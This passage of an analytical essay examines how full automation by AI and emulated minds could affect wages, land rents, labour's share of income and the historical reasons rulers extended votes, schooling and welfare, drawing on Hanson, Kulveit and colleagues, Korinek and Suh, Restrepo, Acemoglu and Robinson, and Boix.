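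Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook improves a lot if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Mild concern for others wouldn't save the lake by itself. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month and costs the other 999 owners $1 each, so he would leave it on only if he valued a dollar of theirs at about 30 cents of his own or more. But people who care only a little about others may still be willing to report a polluter or vote for a fine, and a fine of more than $299 a month would solve the problem.

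### Limits on reproduction

Fines and laws of this kind are also the obvious answer to Hanson. A reader of Overcoming Bias called it unreasonable to assume that everyone would be free to reproduce, because restrictions are most likely where population growth causes trouble, especially for whoever is in charge. The reader thought some parts of the universe might end up crowded and poor, while others would hold populations that didn't want to grow or weren't allowed to.

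Hanson agrees that strong enough control would prevent the outcome, but doubts that anyone could achieve it. Partial limits might not help at all. If some people can evade a limit on births, evaders will make up a growing share of the population. If the law gives reproductive rights in proportion to political power, it favours people who are good at getting power. A country that restricts copying on its own may also fall behind one that doesn't.

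His scepticism seems more justified for human births than for copies of ems. Controlling how many children people have is hard and often cruel, but a billion ems would need many computers and a large, steady supply of electricity, which are fairly easy to find. It is harder to say whether rival governments would agree to look for them.

Bostrom's proposed remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a well-designed superintelligent machine, for example, and it could allow great variety below that level. Because no outside rival could outgrow it, a singleton could tax or restrict minds that did nothing but multiply and use the tax revenue to support minds that lived well.

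However, a power with no rivals has less need to treat anyone well. Under the exception argument, competition between states is one reason governments started looking after their people, so ending competition to prevent overpopulation might remove a protection that people still have. A singleton also might not escape competition entirely. Rulers depend on generals, officials or machines to enforce their orders, and must keep offering them more than potential challengers do. So this remedy works only if people can keep control of the singleton by some means other than being useful to it.

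### Poor copies, rich owners, and the price of land

This does not have to make people poor. Caplan, writing at Econlib after a conversation with Hanson, summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that human ingenuity keeps making resources more plentiful. In their view, wages would fall to subsistence for both people and machines, but people would own land, capital and huge numbers of robots, and could live well on the income. Hanson expects most people to enjoy a comfortable retirement far from the em cities.

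Caplan added that the robots' low wages are not a problem if the robots have no experiences. If they do, almost everyone in this future is poor, and it looks prosperous only because the description includes the owners but not the robots.

Several of Caplan's readers doubted that humans would fare well. One pointed out that a wage just high enough to keep a robot running may be well below what a person needs to live, which would be disastrous for anyone without property. Another thought land rents would rise so far that people who didn't own land could no longer afford somewhere to live, even if food were almost free. A third expected artificial wombs to bring back Malthusian pressure among biological humans too.

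The point about rent is central to a later account by David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an August 2025 podcast interview with Wiblin, he said that full automation would probably look very good for the average person at first. Nearly all goods and services would become cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time while having little influence. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. He wasn't sure which resource, but suggested land or energy.

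Suppose a family with no land of its own spends a tenth of its income on housing and energy. Its income grows by 2 per cent a year, but the price of land and energy grows by 10 per cent because machine businesses keep bidding for more of both. For about the first ten years, the family would have slightly more left over each year for medicine, entertainment and travel. After that it would have less each year, even though its income kept rising, and after about 30 years the same housing and energy would take its whole income. People whose incomes grow more slowly than the economy can therefore go from being relatively poorer to being absolutely poorer, as machine businesses outbid them for things they can't do without.

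A family that owned its land would escape the rent, and its property would gain value every year. Duvenaud worries that other people, or the machines, would come to resent what such owners were keeping. He imagines ten to a hundred people living on an acre that could run millions of virtual minds, which many might consider more deserving. Keeping the acre for a few human brains could begin to seem "criminally decadent".

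He called this one of the vaguer parts of his case, and accepted that people might go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever. Supporting them would cost very little relative to the size of such an economy, so even weak goodwill or habit might be enough. But a change in the law alone could take the acre away, and Duvenaud thinks people could lose the competition for political power well before land or energy runs short.

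## Why markets serve people, and what automation changes

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain why markets usually serve people. Anyone with a few dollars can buy a cup in almost any town in a rich country. Farmers, shippers, roasters and baristas supply it because they want to earn money, and none of them needs to care about the customer. Customers can pay because they work for wages, and they spend those wages on what they want, so firms have to make those things to earn money.

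Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and most of that money comes from work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. In businesses outside farming, it has fallen to its lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn by working.

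Firms respond to what customers can pay for, even when other people have more urgent needs. A drug company has more reason to develop a baldness treatment for people in rich countries than a cure for a disease whose sufferers have no money. If machines did all the work and nothing replaced the lost wages, most people would also be unable to pay, and firms would have little reason to meet their needs.

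People would also lose some of their deliberate influence over the economy. Workers can now strike or refuse jobs in industries they think harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a harmful company could staff itself with capable AI instead, and that unions would have little leverage over employers.

### A hundred workers and nine hundred machines

A simple model shows what happens to wages when machines can replace workers completely. Economists often write output as *Y* = *A*·*K*^0.4·*L*^0.6, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, and *L* is the number of workers. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so labour receives 60 per cent of income and capital 40 per cent.

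Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output, of which they earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. Then 900 machine workers are added, each able to do anything a person can. With the same buildings and equipment, output roughly quadruples, but each worker has a tenth as much capital to work with, and the wage falls to 10^−0.4, or about 40 per cent, of its old level. If investors then increase the capital tenfold, each worker has as much capital as before and the wage returns to its old level.

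| | Before | 900 machine workers, same capital | 900 machine workers, ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 398 | 1,000 |
| Wages of the 100 people | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| Income of the machine workers' owners | 0 | 215 | 540 |
| Income of the capital owners | 40 | 159 | 400 |
| People's wages as a share of output | 60% | 6% | 6% |

People's wages fall to 6 per cent of output in both cases, which is a large relative loss. If capital is fixed, they also lose in absolute terms, because their wages buy less than half of what they used to. With ten times the capital, their wages buy exactly as much as before, although the economy is ten times the size. The table covers only wages, so people who owned some of the machines or capital would do better than it shows.

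Kulveit and colleagues use the term "worker-replacing technological change", from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, to distinguish advanced AI from earlier inventions. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums to do, whereas advanced AI would do that part too.

The first machine worker adds about 0.6 to output, all of which goes to its owner. Even one machine worker lowers the wage slightly, so the 100 people lose about 0.24 between them, and the owners of capital gain the same amount without having done anything. In principle a tax could reverse that transfer and leave everyone at least as well off as before.

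The recovery in the last column depends on investors being able to produce more of everything that workers need. Suppose a quarter of the capital is land, so that *Y* = *A*·*K*^0.3·*T*^0.1·*L*^0.6, with *T* for land. If labour and capital both grow tenfold and land doesn't, the wage falls by about 21 per cent. If they grow a hundredfold, it falls by about 37 per cent. Better technology could make up the difference, but it would have to keep improving as the machine workforce grew. Duvenaud's worry about rent would then apply to wages too, so people could earn less just as land became more expensive.

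### Wages when people can still do some things machines can't

Automation is unlikely to reach every job at once. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do any of the tasks, but machines can do only those up to a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one kind is not much use without more of the others.

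In this model, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. At first, machines take over some tasks, output grows, and people's work becomes more valuable in the tasks that remain. Later, so few tasks are left that only people can do that competition for them pushes wages down.

In Korinek and Suh's starting figures, the economy has 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so labour is about 18 per cent of the total. As long as human-only tasks make up more than 18 per cent of all tasks, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. Below that share, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and competition drives everyone's wage down to the return on a unit of capital. On these figures, that is a little over a third of the starting wage. Wages can therefore collapse while people are still the only ones who can do nearly a fifth of all tasks.

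Investment moves the turning point. With more capital per person, labour stays scarce for longer, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the process as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulate it at four speeds:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
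| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year after wages collapse. Wages then stay flat because the basic model holds technology constant apart from automation. When they also let machines do research, the resulting improvements in technology raise both wages and the return on capital.

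Other changes make the results worse for workers. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If people differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while most workers lose. Slowing automation would help workers in the AGI scenarios, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

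A long delay before wages recover has a precedent. British wages hardly grew during roughly the first half of the nineteenth century, even though industry was expanding. Lintz, in *An overview of arguments for concern about automation*, connects this with weak bargaining power. Early factory work took so little skill that owners could replace strikers, often with children. Wages grew once factories needed skills that were harder to replace. No such skills would remain under full automation, so this history supports the bout-of-automation scenario more than it supports hopes of a recovery after AGI.

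The main uncertainty in the model is whether some tasks will never be automated. Korinek and Suh note that the human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that machines could eventually do everything it does. But people might refuse to let machines do certain jobs.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up after the transition. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do every kind of work, including physical work through robots, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms.

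Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Growing food, producing energy and keeping order are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. They may never take over some supplementary work, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

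Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that machines won't do most human work because it isn't important enough. Restrepo calls it only a possibility. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because firms leave such work to people only while human labor costs less than the computing.

The cost of the computing needed to replace human work limits all human wages. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing that costs $8, no employer will pay her more than $8 an hour for long. She still earns $8 after the supply of computing has doubled and output has grown with it. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero even though wages do not.

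Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, that all computers together perform about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would then be a vanishingly small part of the total. By the same estimates, all of today's computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, though the 10^21 figure dates from 2023 and is now too low. Machines may also need far less computing than a brain to do the same task, so these numbers are a poor guide to when wages would start to suffer.

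Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to. If this were worth more than their current wages, their move would increase total output. But an efficient market already maximizes total output, so workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before AGI, although some individuals may earn less.

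This differs from the example in which wages fell by 60 per cent, because the 100 people there need capital that belongs to someone else. Demand from the 900 machine workers has quadrupled the price of that capital, and the people can't take it to a separate zone for free. Restrepo's model has only skills and computing, so his workers can leave with everything they need.

He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs scarce resources such as land, but expects AGI to help expand their supply. He adds that the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. In the example, workers and capital owners together receive 183 instead of 100. The larger total helps workers only if they own some of the capital or someone shares the income with them.

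How quickly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, one breakthrough can replace a whole profession at once. Its members lose the extra pay they earned for a rare skill, while people in jobs that machines can't yet do may earn much more for a time.

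### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Some people expect the same principle to protect human work. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The robot gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person cooks, the robot writes, and a meal trades for between one and ten reports.

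So people still have some useful trade to do, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. If running the robot costs $1 an hour, it can cook a meal for 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that. A person who cooks one meal an hour therefore earns 10 cents an hour. If her food and rent cost $20 a day, she would need to work 200 hours to pay for each day.

She might not get the job, because someone would have to provide a kitchen, check the food and insure her against accidents. If that cost more than 10 cents a meal, she couldn't find work even if she offered to cook for free.

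Restrepo explains why Ricardo's case is misleading here. If one country is much larger than the other, the larger one will usually produce both goods for itself, and its costs will set the price. A growing machine economy would be like the larger country. If it left an essential kind of work entirely to people, that work would hold back everything else, so machines would have to do it too.

Defenders of comparative advantage rely on machines having other uses. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode about Restrepo's chapter, describes a common comparison between people after AGI and ants. An AGI might still benefit from trading with the ants because its own time is valuable. If a robot could earn $1,000 an hour doing research, nobody would have it cook for less than $100 a meal, so a human cook could earn a very good living.

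This would last only while robots were scarce. As with Hanson's ems, investors would keep adding robots until the return fell to the cost of running them. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow this for years, which could matter a great deal to people working then. But if electricity were the lasting limit, people would also pay more for the energy that heats their homes and produces their food.

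### Work that customers want a person to do

Some customers will pay extra for a human priest, nurse or musician, even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

The demand wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose that in the earlier example, after capital has grown tenfold, all 100 people leave ordinary production to provide services that customers want only from people. The 900 machine workers still produce about 939 units. If the owners spend a fifth of this on human services, the 100 people receive about 188 units in total, three times what they earned before automation, though their share of the economy would still be far smaller than it was then.

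But the money has to come from somebody who owns machines or capital. A hundred people can't pay for electricity by cutting each other's hair. If there are few owners, or they would rather buy more machines, the demand for human work might be very small.

Restrepo also doubts that people would still prefer human service if the alternatives were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Parents of a sick child would probably choose the better doctor, human or not. His argument is convincing for medicine but less so for sport or live music, where people often pay to see a human perform. People still watch human chess tournaments, although engines have been better than every human player for years.

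Even well-paid work of this kind would give people little bargaining power. If every musician went on strike, concerts would stop, but factories, tax offices and armies would keep running. So wages could survive full automation even if institutions no longer depended on workers in the way the exception argument describes.

### The comparison with horses

Some economists, including Wassily Leontief in the 1980s, have compared human workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the mid-1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Once farmers had tractors, a horse's work was often worth less than its feed, even though horses were as strong as before and still had a comparative advantage in some tasks.

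The fall also came after a long period of growth. Railways had increased the demand for horses, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. Nobody in 1890 could have predicted from the number of working horses that engines would soon replace them.

Unlike horses, many people own houses, savings or pension rights, and they can vote to tax machines and share the proceeds. Horses' owners also decided how many to breed, while no employer decides how many people are born. So even permanent unemployment need not reduce the human population as it reduced the number of horses.

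These differences offer people an income without wages, but they don't make human work more valuable, so the comparison still holds for the labour market. Premise 4 is that nothing else would sustain institutions once they stopped needing people. This raises the question of whether property and votes would protect people who had no work to withhold.

The United States has several million horses again, mostly for riding and racing. Like nostalgic jobs, these horses depend on people who like them and can afford to keep them.

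### Why firms would switch, and whom they would serve

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect firms to replace people once AI can do their work:

- Competition: companies that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't.
- Scale: firms can copy AI systems, like ems, far faster than they can train people.
- Regulation: employers of people pay payroll taxes and must follow rules on minimum wages and safety, but few such rules apply to AI systems.
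- Expectations: students and employers who expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it, so fewer people have the skill and firms have more reason to use AI.

The last of these could start before AI is good enough to replace people. If young people avoid accountancy because they expect AI to replace accountants, a shortage of accountants ten years later would push firms towards AI, even if people would have done the job better. Governments could change the third fairly easily, for example by taxing AI and people's work at similar rates, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such policies.

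Once machines do most of the work, people might also stop being the main customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could leave people unable to buy necessities. Machine businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as Duvenaud fears. Or firms could stop making resource-intensive goods for people and maintaining the supply chains behind those goods, because serving machines is more profitable.

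The second is less convincing on its own. People's spending can fall from 70 per cent of the economy to 5 per cent without falling in absolute terms, and a bakery that profits from its customers has no reason to close just because data centres spend more than they do. Firms already make money from serving very small groups, such as left-handed guitarists. They would stop supplying people only if people had less to spend, or if inputs such as a bakery's flour, premises and electricity became so expensive that firms could no longer cover their costs.

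People might also no longer understand what is happening in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and to influence what consumers buy. At the extreme, they compare people with cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison assumes that people stop making these decisions altogether, which goes well beyond losing their jobs.

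### The labour market to the end of 2026

Most of the fall in the US labour share happened before AI could do much useful work, so it is not clear evidence that this has begun. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and then to 52.8. The Federal Reserve official Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) says it has been building for fifty years.

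According to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the recent gains in productivity also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Other explanations for workers' falling share of income include weaker unions, globalisation and mergers (Common Dreams, *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*, 2026). The AI boom may have contributed recently by increasing profits, even where it has not replaced workers.

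Workers' share has fallen, but so far the average worker can still buy more than before. Mother Jones quotes an estimate that workers' earnings after inflation have risen by about 12.5 per cent since the start of the century, which is a small gain for such a long period. The fall in workers' share also shows that they can lose a large part of it while firms still depend heavily on them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and find no general loss of jobs that they can link to AI. But in June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent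 in July 2025.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant.

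Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at knowledge gained through practice. This explanation fits the pattern, but if employers stop training beginners, it is unclear where future experienced workers will come from.

They stress that their figures don't prove AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. AI probably accounts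 for part of the decline, but nobody has established how much.

We can't tell from these studies whether full automation is coming. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, machines can do everything within two decades, yet wages still rise in the early years, just as they do under business as usual. Stable employment today is therefore compatible with either future. The Stanford results also come from an economy where firms still need experienced people, so they can't show what would happen to pay if firms needed nobody.

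They show which groups are affected first, and later data could help distinguish the models. If employers also start hiring fewer experienced workers, and base pay falls while output grows much faster than 2 per cent a year, the AGI scenarios will look more likely. If the young people who miss out on exposed jobs find work elsewhere at similar pay, the change will look more like earlier waves of automation.

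## Why rulers extended votes, schooling and welfare

Under Premise 2, states are much like firms, in that rulers gave ordinary people votes, schools and pensions because they needed something in return. Extending the vote was a large concession in nineteenth-century Europe, because rich minorities controlled the parliaments and a poor majority with votes could tax them. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867, when many urban workers got the vote, to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, although part of the increase paid for a world war.

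Researchers have offered four main reasons why rulers extended votes, schooling and welfare: they feared revolt, needed soldiers, needed skilled workers, or had less to lose from democracy because of industrial wealth. Some rulers may also have come to believe that ordinary people deserved a say.

### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Paying people off while keeping power would be less effective, because people know that a government that pays only when it fears unrest will stop paying once the unrest ends.

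Suppose the elite can pay each poor household at most £10 a year, and a successful revolution would be worth £5 a year to the household. If the poor can threaten revolt only one year in ten, and the elite pays only in those years, its promise of payments is worth about £1 a year in the long run, so households do better to revolt while they can. Extending the vote prevents this, because a poor majority can then award itself the £10 every year. If the poor can threaten revolt seven years in ten, the promise is worth £7 a year, which is more than a revolution would bring, so the elite can keep power.

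A well-organised working class may get welfare without real power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck's government introduced social insurance while parliament still couldn't choose ministers. Around 1950, when communism threatened both South Korea and Taiwan, South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both became democracies only much later.

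The timing of British reform fits the theory fairly well. Parliament passed the first Reform Act in 1832, two years after the Swing Riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to give better-off workers the vote, but most of the Commons saw no need. An economic slump followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

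Acemoglu and Robinson also test other explanations. They doubt that Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elite, because it is hard to see why those ideas would have taken so much longer to work in Sweden and Germany than in Britain and France. They also doubt that the Conservatives passed the 1867 Reform Act to win grateful voters. The party's support was mainly rural, but the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and 45 per cent in the counties, and the party lost the next election. However, they accept that changing values probably explain votes for women, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution.

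Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed citizens was decisive. He finds little correlation worldwide between civilian weapon ownership and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but rebels needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that citizens don't need to be able to win, as long as they are hard to suppress.

This evidence only partly answers Acemoglu and Robinson, because it is mostly about guns, while their case is based on riots, strikes and political movements. Their own evidence is limited too, since they examine only four countries closely and admit that the American case is more mixed. Nineteenth-century Europe also had so much unrest that a historian could find some before almost any reform.

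### A simplified rule for when elites concede

The reasoning can be reduced to one condition. Elites concede democracy when

*D* < *pR* + *S*

where *D* is what democracy would cost them, *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *R* is what they would lose if it did, and *S* is their losses from strikes and disorder. This is a simplification. Real elites disagree among themselves and misjudge the odds, and the rule ignores the choice between paying people off and giving them votes.

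Suppose the elite would lose 20 under democracy (*D*), 90 in a successful revolt (*R*) and 10 from strikes (*S*), and a revolt has a 20 per cent chance of success. If they refuse democracy, their expected loss is 0.2 × 90 + 10 = 28. That is more than 20, so they concede. Now suppose machines do all the work and guard the government, so strikes do the elite no harm and a revolt has only a 2 per cent chance of success. The expected loss from refusing falls to 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, which is less than 20, so they don't concede.

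With these numbers, either change alone would be enough for the elite to refuse democracy. If strikes stopped mattering but revolts were as dangerous as before, the elite would lose 18 by refusing. If strikes still did damage but revolts had become hopeless, they would lose 11.8. Both are less than the 20 they would lose from democracy. If democracy would lose them only 5, however, they would concede in both cases and refuse only if both threats disappeared. So the effect of partial automation depends a lot on how much the elite have to lose from democracy.

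### Mass armies

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) points out that many countries introduced universal suffrage during or just after a world war. Austria, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands did so in 1918 or 1919, France and Italy in 1946, and Belgium in 1948. In 1910 only 22 per cent of Germany's population, 18 per cent of Britain's and 8 per cent of Italy's could vote. During the First World War, Germany and France drafted roughly a fifth of their people, and Britain mobilised 13 per cent.

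A government can force men into uniform, but it can't easily make them fight hard, because officers can't watch everyone. It can promise them rewards after the war, but it will then have less reason to keep its word. As with revolts, giving them the vote makes the promise last. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that elites may keep a wartime promise of votes because another war could follow soon, and soldiers who had been cheated wouldn't fight in it.

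Their model and Acemoglu and Robinson's have similar results:

| What the elite concede | Revolt (Acemoglu and Robinson) | War (Ticchi and Vindigni) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Revolt is never a threat | Defeat would cost the elite little |
| Votes | Revolt is a threat only occasionally | Defeat would cost them a moderate amount |
| Welfare without votes | Revolt is a threat often | Defeat would cost them a great deal |

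In the war model, elites concede votes only if soldiers also need a fairly large reward to fight. Prussia is Ticchi and Vindigni's main example of the last row. After Napoleon defeated its army in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and later introduced conscription, but made only marginal political reforms.

If these models are right, dependence explains welfare more directly than it explains votes. Rulers who always need their people can reward them with land or pensions and stay in power. People get votes when rulers need them badly but only from time to time, because promises of future money are then hard to believe. By the same reasoning, people who expect to lose their usefulness should ask for votes or property now rather than payments later, though this helps only if nobody can take the votes or property back.

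The dates suggest that war played a role, but they don't isolate its effect. Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same events to support their theory that rulers extended the vote to prevent revolution, since the Russian Revolution and the collapse of the German army made revolution look likely in both Germany and Sweden. War and the threat of revolution are also hard to separate as explanations, because soldiers in a defeated mass army are armed and angry.

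Researchers also disagree about why women got the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni think women got it in return for war work, such as replacing men in factories, while Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it to changing values. France doesn't fit the first view well, because French women did a lot of this work between 1914 and 1918 but couldn't vote until 1945.

Ticchi and Vindigni cite Downing's argument that the wars of early modern Europe destroyed many of the continent's parliaments. They think this fits their theory, because professional soldiers fought those wars and rulers who hired them didn't need the cooperation of the population. After 1815 most European governments went back to small professional armies, and democracy spread slowly for the rest of the century. An army of machines would be more like these professional armies than the conscript armies of 1914, which supports the pessimists.

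Wars also cost money. Von Knebel notes that citizens demanded the vote in return for higher taxes, and thinks taxpayers might still restrain governments after machines replace soldiers. But under full automation, most people would have no wages to tax.

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage link mass warfare to heavier taxes on the rich. In their account, people demanded that the rich give up money when others were giving up their lives. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), the political scientist Carles Boix disputes the wider view that war made twentieth-century incomes more equal. He attributes the greater equality mainly to industry's growing need for skilled workers.

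### Industry's need for skills

Boix distinguishes three kinds of capitalism by the workers they needed. The factories of nineteenth-century Manchester replaced artisans with unskilled workers, including many women and children. Labour's share of British income fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760.

Detroit represents the second kind. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read operating instructions and install, repair and improve machines. Average annual pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924, though part of the rise was inflation. The third kind is Silicon Valley, whose firms mainly want highly educated workers. In the United States, output per hour of work doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings hardly changed.

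Manchester's factory owners depended on workers as much as Detroit's did, but they could easily replace individual workers, which helped keep wages low. Boix attributes broad prosperity to employers' need for skills that many people could learn. AI could end that need while people still had plenty of work.

The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav have argued that factory owners had a reason to support public schooling because industry needed skills, and educated workers made the owners' capital more productive. This would explain why rich people paid for other people's children to go to school. It would also make schooling one of the first things at risk if machines no longer needed skilled operators.

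However, mass schooling often began too early for either voters or twentieth-century factories to have caused it. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2020) finds that state-controlled primary schooling emerged about a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that became democracies, most people had access to primary education before democratization.

Paglayan uses data on 109 countries over 200 years. Among other methods, she compares changes in enrolment in countries that became democracies with changes over the same period in countries that didn't. On average, democracy had little or no effect on enrolment. It could expand schooling where most people had lacked access, as one would expect if poor voters wanted schools, but few countries were in that position.

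Acemoglu and Robinson had used schooling as evidence that democracy benefits the poor. In Britain, for example, the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. But some of their French evidence fits Paglayan's view better. Primary enrolment in France rose from 51 to 68 per cent under the Second Empire, whose ruler, Napoleon III, had taken power in a coup.

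These findings are less of a problem for Galor and Moav, since an autocrat can want skilled workers too. Paglayan lists industrialisation among the reasons autocrats might build schools, along with redistribution, loyalty and a shared national identity. Her later book, *Raised to Obey*, emphasises order more. According to a conference abstract, *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies*, she shows that when internal threats made elites more afraid of mass violence, governments invested in primary schools to discipline children.

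If she is right, a government that no longer needed workers might still run schools as long as it feared disorder. But it would care much more about whether children learned to obey than whether they learned chemistry, and parents might have little success in getting the teaching improved.

### What democracy costs the rich

Fear of revolt, strikes and defeat all make refusing democracy more expensive. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also asks what makes conceding cheaper. People accept democracy when they can live with losing an election, and he thinks three economic conditions make this easier for the rich:

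- Equality: when incomes are closer together, the majority has less reason to demand heavy taxes.
- Income: as people become richer, they mind less about losing any particular sum.
- Mobile wealth: owners can move money and some businesses abroad, so voters have a reason not to tax them too heavily. Landowners can't move their fields.

Boix counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries where income per head was below $2,500, and a third where it was between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened where it was above $10,000, or roughly $20,000 in today's money.

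His explanation assumes more than it first appears to. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. Then a tax that takes half of someone's income does equal harm whether they earn $20,000 or $20 million, because it undoes one doubling. Getting richer would make the rich less hostile to a fixed bill, but not to a fixed tax rate. For them to become less hostile to a fixed rate, extra income would have to lose its value even faster.

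Another possibility is that equality protected democracy and high incomes simply went along with it. Boix replies that severe poverty, once a major cause of revolutions and coups, has nearly disappeared from rich countries. He also cites research on all sovereign countries since 1900, which finds that inequality stops threatening democracy once a country is rich enough.

That research can't show what would happen under full automation, because nearly all the rich democracies it covers also needed workers. The main exceptions to the link between wealth and democracy are oil exporters, which can be rich without relying much on their people's work.

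Boix expects that under full automation, rich countries would have higher average incomes and more mobile wealth, both of which favour democracy. But all income from production would go to the owners of capital, and inequality could become extreme if AI was expensive to develop. It could be less severe if machines became cheap enough for most people to own some. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a 2022 summary of his book, Boix rejects the common claim that automation must concentrate wealth in a few hands.

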